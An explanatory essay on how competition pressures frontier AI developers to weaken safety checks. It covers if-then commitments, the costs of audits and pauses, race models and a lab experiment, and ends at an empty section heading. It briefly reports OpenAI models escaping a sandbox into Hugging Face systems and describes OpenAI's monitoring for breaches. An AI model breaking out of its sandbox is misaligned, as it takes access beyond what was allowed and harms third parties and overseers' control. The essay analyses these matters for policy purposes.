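# Competitive pressure on AI safety commitments, and the case for audits and pauses

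## The safety checks AI developers promise, and why they can look like friction

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Since 2023 most of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine the results, add protections, and in some cases hold a model back until the protections work. These checks take time and money, so a company that carries them out may fall behind a less careful rival. To a developer, a safety check is friction, meaning anything that slows the building and release of a model or raises its cost. In 2026 Anthropic, long the company with the strongest reputation for safety, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Its decision made it a pressing question whether developers should keep the checks despite the friction,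 and what would make them do so.

### Who competes, and for what

Three companies lead the field in December 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok well behind them, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on models from other companies. Commentators disagree about which two companies are in front. Pejic sees a contest between Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI running short of ways to raise money. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, sees one between Anthropic and OpenAI and gives their models the same score of 174. When the leaders are that close, a delay of a few weeks could plausibly change who is ahead.

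AI developers compete most visibly for customers. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic collects 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models from their own software, nearly double OpenAI's share, and took in $17 billion in the third quarter compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Revenue at both companies is growing by roughly 50% a quarter, so three months is a long time to go without a new product.

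AI developers need capital because their models require vast amounts of computing power, and Pejic argues that cash at the frontier often turns directly into better models. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market debut and an accompanying private share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. An analyst's description of the companies as "burning through cash to win the AI race", quoted in the Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), therefore doesn't quite fit Anthropic. But Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, and that commitment puts more pressure on it than its past spending does, because it can only cover the bill if sales keep climbing.

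Developers also compete for staff. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Pejic's article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. Developers compete for the lead in capability too, which may be worth more than the sales it brings. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. If having a lead helps a developer extend it, a developer that delays risks losing more than a few weeks of revenue.

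### One model, from training to release

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through a network and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The first safety check can come during training, when the developer or an outsider runs an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a test halfway through training reveals an ability the developer has no safeguards for, the developer can stop the run until it has them, which is called a training pause.

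Once training ends, the developer's own staff usually start using the model well before the public does. It is easy to think of this stage as harmless, since nobody outside has access. Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason to doubt that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety, so a model that misbehaved internally could damage that work or weaken the training of later models. A developer can respond with a limit on internal use, for instance by restricting which systems the model may touch or which staff may run it. OpenAI's framework draws the line by severity. In the extracts that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards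 before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and studies these policies.)

Most safety checks happen just before release. The developer runs its fullest set of evaluations, and teams of testers try to break the safeguards, which is known as red teaming. This is also a natural time for an audit, in which an independent party examines whether the developer's safety claims are accurate and its practices are sound. An audit is broader than an outside evaluation, which might show that a model refuses requests for help with a weapon. An auditor would also check whether the developer tested the version it is about to sell and whether anyone acted on the results.

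The developer then decides whether to release the model on schedule, delay it to fix a problem, or withhold it, which means not releasing the finished model at all or giving it only to selected users. A "pause" is any temporary stop to training, internal use or release that lasts until the developer has met some condition. Checks continue after launch because developers keep changing models that are already on sale. Google, for example, promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

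### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework sets out an AI developer's commitments on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

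The stricter frameworks center on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development until it does.

The primer's worked example concerns weapons advice. Few people today know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and even fewer want to, but a model that could coach a novice would make expert advice available to anyone who wanted it. The "if", or tripwire, is that a model can advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. The primer suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10% for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably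 fail to get such advice, and must guard the weights so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights need guarding because anyone who holds them can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release or even store the model.

The ideal test of whether a model had reached the tripwire would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody is going to run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless substitute in a real laboratory, but this is expensive and takes months. Far more often, they give the model a quiz on biology and chemistry. The quiz is meant to be strictly easier than the real task, so a model that fails it would presumably fail as a weapons adviser too. A good score is much less conclusive, because the model may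 have memorised similar questions, or it may answer textbook questions well but give poor guidance at the bench. A poor score can also be misleading if the testers didn't work hard enough to bring out the model's best performance. For these reasons, the primer recommends a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived.

Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect to pay for little more than some tests. The drawback of this flexibility is that the promise depends heavily on the tests and on the people who interpret them.

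### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Nearly all of these checks began as voluntary promises. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised in July to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". In 2023, the companies did not promise to do anything in particular if a test went badly.

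The Seoul commitments of May 2024 nominally filled that gap. Sixteen organisations, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, promised to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. But each organisation would set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

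Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's Code of Practice places similar duties on the companies that sign it. Developers still write most of the substance of these frameworks themselves.

### Why a developer might want out of its own promises

The case for worrying about competition, and for insisting on the checks in spite of it, runs as follows.

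1. Checks cost the developer time, money or market position.
2. Rivals who skip the checks gain what the careful developer gives up.
3. Each developer is therefore tempted to weaken its own checks, even if it would prefer a world in which everyone kept them.
4. The harm that the checks prevent falls largely on people outside the company, so the developer's own reckoning leaves much of it out. That is the reason to insist on the checks.

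Gallagher makes the competitive part of this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher's strongest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky says the if-then structure created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting the capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he was also explaining why the company had abandoned the structure, which is a reason to read him with some care. Under this pressure, a developer can usually avoid a promised pause without openly breaking the promise, by concluding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. The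 Carnegie Endowment primer, though written to promote if-then commitments, concedes that nobody should expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as smoke from a factory. AI developers have themselves supplied some evidence that their technology could impose one. Nolan reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders would then lose what they paid for their shares, but people who never owned any could lose much more, with no insurer to compensate them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains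 that the same document contains little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic's legal form is meant to correct for this. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. This duty is better than none, but the company's directors decide how much weight each consideration gets.

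The claim most open to doubt is that rivals gain by skipping checks. They might not if customers or staff punish carelessness, or if a disaster would ruin their business. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a hoped-for "race to the top", in which developers compete on the quality of their safeguards because they can't sell powerful models without them. Someone would have to enforce that condition. The externality means that a developer weighing a check against its own profits will tend to undervalue it, even if everyone involved is honest. It doesn't prove that any particular check is worth having, since a delay also harms outsiders, such as the patients or programmers who would have used the model sooner.

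### Useful friction and waste

Developers are sometimes right to complain about friction, because a safety process can involve months of paperwork and protect nobody. A workable test of a check's usefulness is whether any plausible result would lead the developer to delay a release, add a safeguard or restrict access. If none would, even a rigorous-looking check is wasted effort.

By this standard, a test that nine in ten models pass is still useful as long as the developer would hold back the tenth. If-then commitments are meant to limit the burden of safeguards by requiring the expensive ones only for models that reach the tripwire.

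Even a check that works can be wasted if its result binds nobody. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, published a rule against releasing any model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, explaining that the rule did not apply to coding models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors look for the same weakness at Anthropic. The filing shows who can pause a release, and Sharma suggests investors find out whether they could still do so after the company missed a revenue target.

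A check is also wasteful if its result is known in advance. Gallagher makes this point about audits, which add little when a company has written itself a standard it can hardly fail. Tests can also become uninformative without anyone intending it. The biology quiz was useful while models did badly on it, because a bad score ruled out the danger. Once every new model does well, the quiz no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and the developer has to pay for the slow laboratory trial or rely on judgement. Something like this has already happened with tests of whether models can automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2023) wrote in its running history of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that capability with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

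Cutting waste and weakening a commitment can look the same from outside. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late, found that the extra time had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". That reason is sensible, because a rushed test that misses what a model can do is of little use. But the change also doubled the time a model could improve between tests, and a company that only wanted fewer interruptions would have made the same change and could have given the same reason.

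## What audits, delays and withheld releases cost a developer

Testers and their computers cost a frontier developer relatively little, but a late release can cost it a great deal. A developer that wants fewer interruptions is therefore usually concerned about delays as well as salaries.

### Staff and computing power for tests

As an illustration, if thirty specialists spent six weeks testing a model and each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the work would cost about $3.5 million. An outside team of the same size and seniority would cost roughly the same. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day, so the company takes in $3.5 million in about half an hour. Computing power for the tests could multiply the cost several times, but the total would still be small relative to revenue.

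EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI cut its testing of some models from months to days. This is a second-hand summary, but it fits the idea that developers are more concerned about delays than about wages.

Safety laws add paperwork, though perhaps less than one would guess. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its existing practices to California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and said that some of those practices go further than the law requires. For such a company, a law adds only the work it would not have done anyway, mostly reporting and legal review, and takes away its freedom to drop the required practices later. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that complying with competition rules such as the EU's Digital Markets Act diverts engineers and capital from Western AI companies while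 their Chinese rivals carry no comparable burden. Because that argument is about competition rules, it is a poor guide to the cost of a safety evaluation.

Securing the computers on which a model trains seems to cost much more than testing the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. OpenAI then stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and its staff reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, and because it was writing to reassure readers, it had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

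### Monitoring, and what the 20% is a share of

The same post contains the most widely repeated figure for the resources safety work takes. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output, while separate computing adjusts its weights during training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, needs a lot of both kinds of computing, and the 20% applies only to inference.

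The 20% figure also applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. In August, OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools, plus all tool use by a stronger model, Astra. If a company used 100 units of computing power, 40 of them on monitored inference, monitoring would add 8 units and increase its total use by 8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* nonetheless describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That would be wrong even for a cluster that ran only monitored inference, because adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of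 work makes monitoring a sixth of the total.

The 20% is an average over very different workloads. Detectors that need little computing power read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need far more. More false alarms therefore presumably mean more computing power used. They presumably also mean more disruption, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

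OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tool use by outside customers, "with significant compute cost", according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document it published with the model. Constantin reports that the company has said it won't pass the cost of its monitoring on to customers, so the cost has to come out of its own margins.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) gives Anthropic's computing expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.9 billion, more than half its revenue. If a fifth of that had gone on inference that needed monitoring, the monitoring would have cost about $360 million at OpenAI's rate, or $2 million a day. The true cost could be higher for a company that is short of chips, because chips used for monitoring can't serve customers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and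 risky* warns that without enough capacity "Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence".

### Idle chips and postponed sales

A pause in training leaves expensive hardware underused. For example, a developer that buys 100,000 chips at $35,000 each spends $3.5 billion. If it writes the chips off evenly over four years, they lose about $2.4 million of value a day, so eleven idle days cost about $26 million. A developer that rents its chips would owe rent for those days instead.

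Few pauses would idle the whole cluster. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations while its largest planned run was on hold, and a company short of capacity could use some of its chips to serve customers. The $26 million is therefore closer to an upper limit on the cost of idle hardware.

If the pause also delays the release by eleven days, the developer loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought, because its existing products keep selling. The table shows this loss for several possible increases over Anthropic's sales of $185 million a day.

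| Rise in sales from the new model | Revenue forgone in 11 days | Left after paying for inference | Value lost on idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $7 million | $26 million |
| 5% | $102 million | $34 million | $26 million |
| 10% | $203 million | $68 million | $26 million |
| 25% | $508 million | $169 million | $26 million |

The third column accounts for inference spending, which falls when a developer makes fewer sales. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship model and spent $4 billion on inference, which leaves a third of the revenue. The table uses the same proportion. Postponed sales cost the developer more than idle chips once the new model would raise revenue by about 1.3%, or by about 4% after paying for inference.

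A successful release can probably do much better than 4%. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a summary of recent press reports by the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that GPT-6 sold well after OpenAI released it in September. OpenAI then expected its annualised revenue to rise from about $50 billion to at least $70 billion by the end of the year. If one new model had caused that whole increase, which is surely too generous an assumption, an eleven-day delay would have cost about $600 million in revenue.

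But the increase hadn't come by the end of November. OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, even though it released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. How much a developer gains by releasing a model on time depends on how much customers want it.

A developer may recover some of the forgone revenue later if the new model stays on sale for longer, but not if the next model arrives on its original date. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months, from August to December 2025, so an eleven-day delay would have taken away about 9% of that time.

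### Lost position against rivals

The damage can outlast the delay if customers commit to a rival. PitchBook, which supplies data to investors, gives some reason to think this risk is limited. Its *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, has a half-life of six to twelve months. Taken literally, eleven days would use up 2% to 4% of a lead. *Anthropic* also argues that the company's coding tool is so deeply integrated into customers' software systems that they would not leave for a better model. But similar integration with a rival's tool would make it hard to win back a new customer who signed with that rival during the delay.

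Other customers switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers buy access to many companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra attracted 5.9% of spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same stage, according to Huxiu. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its figures overstate how readily the average business switches. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue still has reason to worry about losing these buyers. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

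A developer that withholds a model altogether gives up all its outside sales but can still use it to write code and run experiments. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then its top model, and did not plan to release it. A developer might also withhold a model because it costs too much to run, so not all the missing revenue should be attributed to safety. R&D World reported that Anthropic was subsidising Mythos when only the Project Glasswing consortium could use it. If the price was below the cost of running the model, selling it to everyone at that price would have increased both revenue and losses.

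### Secrets, and findings that block a release

Outside auditors need to see information that a developer would rather keep private. The developer reveals the most to an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's and may learn how it trains its models and what it plans to release. The developer can keep its weights on its own machines and have the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement, but the evaluator will still remember any useful training methods and might later work for a rival.

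Anthropic seems to find the exposure that comes with audits tolerable. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. That would make sense if Anthropic expects exposure to harm it less than delay, though it may also hope that the evaluators will earn it some trust.

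An audit can also find a problem serious enough to stop a release. Suppose a model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, and an audit has a 5% chance of delaying it by three months. The expected loss is about $83 million in revenue, more than twenty times the cost of the thirty testers. A developer that considers only its own sales could reasonably worry much more about a delay than about the price of the audit.

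If the check found a real danger, though, releasing the model would also have cost the developer money, and the developer should subtract that loss from the $83 million cost of the delay. It bears the full $83 million only if the alarm is false or the harm would have fallen entirely on other people.

### Private and social cost

When a developer loses a sale to a rival, society usually loses much less than the developer does, because the rival profits from the sale instead. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a service that is worth $150 to it and costs the developer $60 to supply. If the release is delayed, the customer pays a rival $100 for a service that is worth $140 to it and also costs $60 to supply. The developer loses $40 of profit and the rival gains $40, so society loses only the $10 by which the customer is worse off.

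If the customer has no alternative, the delay costs society more than it costs the developer. Society loses $90, which is the developer's $40 plus the $50 of benefit the customer would have enjoyed above the price. This is the concern when a developer withholds a model that can do something no other can. Giving the model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, recovers part of the loss if the users who need it most are among them.

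When the leading models are close substitutes, a developer that judges a short delay by its own losses will greatly overstate the harm to everyone else. A pause by all the leading developers at once would reverse this. None of them would lose customers to the others, but users would have to make do with the old models.

Society shares some of the smaller costs with the developer, because engineers who run tests can't do other work and idle chips produce nothing. A training secret that leaks to a competitor is more like a lost sale, since the competitor's customers may get a better model.

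### What the developer gets back

Avoided incidents are the most obvious return on this spending and the hardest to count. In its filing, as summarised by EconoTimes, Anthropic warns investors that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves legally, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely those outcomes are. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face breach is better evidence. The company had to halt work across its research systems and rebuild them in a hurry. Stronger isolation from the start might have prevented some of that disruption, but not all of it, because OpenAI also tightened its controls after tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

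A developer can lose much less by catching a problem early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways existing evaluations had missed. Only a limited group inside OpenAI was using it, so no customer lost a product when the company suspended access. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring around the failures, then restored access for some of the group. It could also apply the new tests to later models.

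There is less evidence that customers will pay extra for a model that has passed more checks. PitchBook's analysts found Claude's coding tool embedded in customers' compliance systems, which suggests that businesses value a dependable supplier, but dependable software is not necessarily safe AI. Restraint can also put buyers off. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that the company now warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

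## How competition gives each developer a reason to skip checks

How much a developer loses by running a check depends partly on whether its rivals run it too. Economists analyse this kind of problem as a game, a simplified model in which each player's result depends on what the others choose.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B are racing to release a model. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. If both run their safety checks, each wins half the time and expects 50 on average. If only A skips the checks, it wins 80% of the time, but a winner that skipped them has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A therefore expects 64 (100 × 80% × 80%), while B expects 20. If both skip, each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected earnings from 50 to 40.

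| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A expects 50, B expects 50 | A expects 20, B expects 64 |
| A skips | A expects 64, B expects 20 | A expects 40, B expects 40 |

A does better by skipping whether B checks (64 against 50) or skips (40 against 20). B is in the same position, so both skip and expect 40, even though both could have expected 50 if they had both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When rivals each cut safety because the others do or might, they are in a race to the bottom.

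A disaster would wipe out both developers' winnings, but a 20% chance of one is too low to change their choice. If B checks, A prefers to check only when the probability of disaster exceeds 37.5%, because skipping is then worth less than 50. If B skips, the probability has to exceed 60%. Either developer would therefore skip even if it saw a one in three chance of ruining everyone, itself included.

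Between 37.5% and 60%, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 50%, for example, A does better by checking if B checks (50 against 40) and by skipping if B skips (25 against 20). At the same level of danger, two developers would both check if they trusted each other and both skip if they didn't.

The result also depends on how much the checks slow a developer down. With the risk of disaster back at 20%, skipping them never benefits the developer if it raises the chance of winning to less than 60%. Skipping a few days of testing in a long race probably wouldn't raise the chance that far, but skipping a pause of several months with a rival close behind easily could.

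Real developers also face this choice repeatedly, because they release new models every few months. Suppose A and B each keep checking as long as the other has never skipped, and neither knows which round will be the last. A can gain 14 by skipping once, but it then loses 10 in every later round, because both will be skipping. If A expects two or more further rounds, it does better to keep checking. This deterrent works only if B can find out that A skipped.

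### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

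The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, and this is worth more to it when enmity between teams is greater. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster, but a team's own carelessness only matters if it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time when *n* teams are evenly matched. Adding teams therefore reduces the risk each team takes by being careless, without reducing the advantage it gains. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and μ is the highest capability a team can have. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.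 Below the maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
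| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk because it shows teams when the race is close. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it is only as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to take more risk to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

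Adding teams or making capabilities public does not always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take safety risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With capabilities ranging up to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

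Taken literally, the model predicts that two developers who know they are exactly level will take no precautions at all. Anthropic and OpenAI are close to level on at least one scoreboard, and both spend substantial amounts on checks, so the model leaves out something important. The missing factors may be customers, laws and the prospect of another race in a few months. The model is more useful for judging whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

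Even the direction of the effect is doubtful for developers' knowledge of each other, which matters because audits would reveal more about what each developer has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

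The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, the leader stops purely out of self-interest and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, such as between 37.5% and 60% in the two-developer game, either outcome is possible.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm can hide a new model from its rival, the bigger the lead it can build before the rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so they can use knowledge only to judge how close the race is. Developers today respond to each other throughout the year, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis fits them better, at least until one developer gains a lead that nobody can close.

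Developers race partly to win the prize and partly because each ignores most of the danger it adds for the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two motives by modelling the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the motives can be removed.

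These numbers describe a scenario, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed, which more or less guaranteed the contest a large role. The model is more informative about what happens when one company slows down alone. In the model, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than if every company followed the same rule.

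### When cooperation is easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, list five factors in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that make developers more likely to keep up their safety work. Four correspond to the payoffs in the two-developer game. Cooperation becomes easier if checking together is worth more than 50, if a developer that checks alone gets more than 20, if one that skips alone gets less than 64, or if skipping together is worth less than 40. A fine for skipping, for example, would lower the 64 and the 40.

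The remaining factor is how much a developer trusts its rival to check. In the version of the game with a 50% chance of disaster, a developer should check if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to check. In the original version, a developer does better by skipping even if its rival is certain to check.

Developers can cooperate in this sense and still compete fiercely over everything else. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which already make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

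They also say the problem depends on an advantage to being first, which may not exist. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The evidence for AI is mixed, since some business customers build a developer's tools deep into their own systems while others switch developers within weeks.

### An experiment with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do, whereas formal models assume that players calculate. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development.

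Choosing Safe moved a participant forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both participants chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But most of the money came from a prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

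Only participants who won or tied risked losing everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of doing so, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% versions. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more Safe choices in the 90% version than in the 60% version. They had also predicted that participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, so those findings need a new experiment to confirm them.

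The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rival. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to move someone from choosing it half the time to about 70% of the time. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would produce the same pattern without any copying. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance an analysis that allows for this. In that analysis, when a participant had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

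The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

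The rules of the game may help explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the prize. One such choice in nine rounds carried a risk of less than 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version. Players also had good reason to watch their rival closely, because a lead of half a step was worth as much as a lead of five.

No laboratory game can show how often a company would behave this way. These participants played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, with no staff who might resign, no customers to lose and no regulator. They saw every move their rival made, whereas a developer may never learn that a competitor cut a test short. Only the participant who took the risk suffered the setback, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt others. It also had no comparison group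 playing alone, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

### Harm that never reaches the developer

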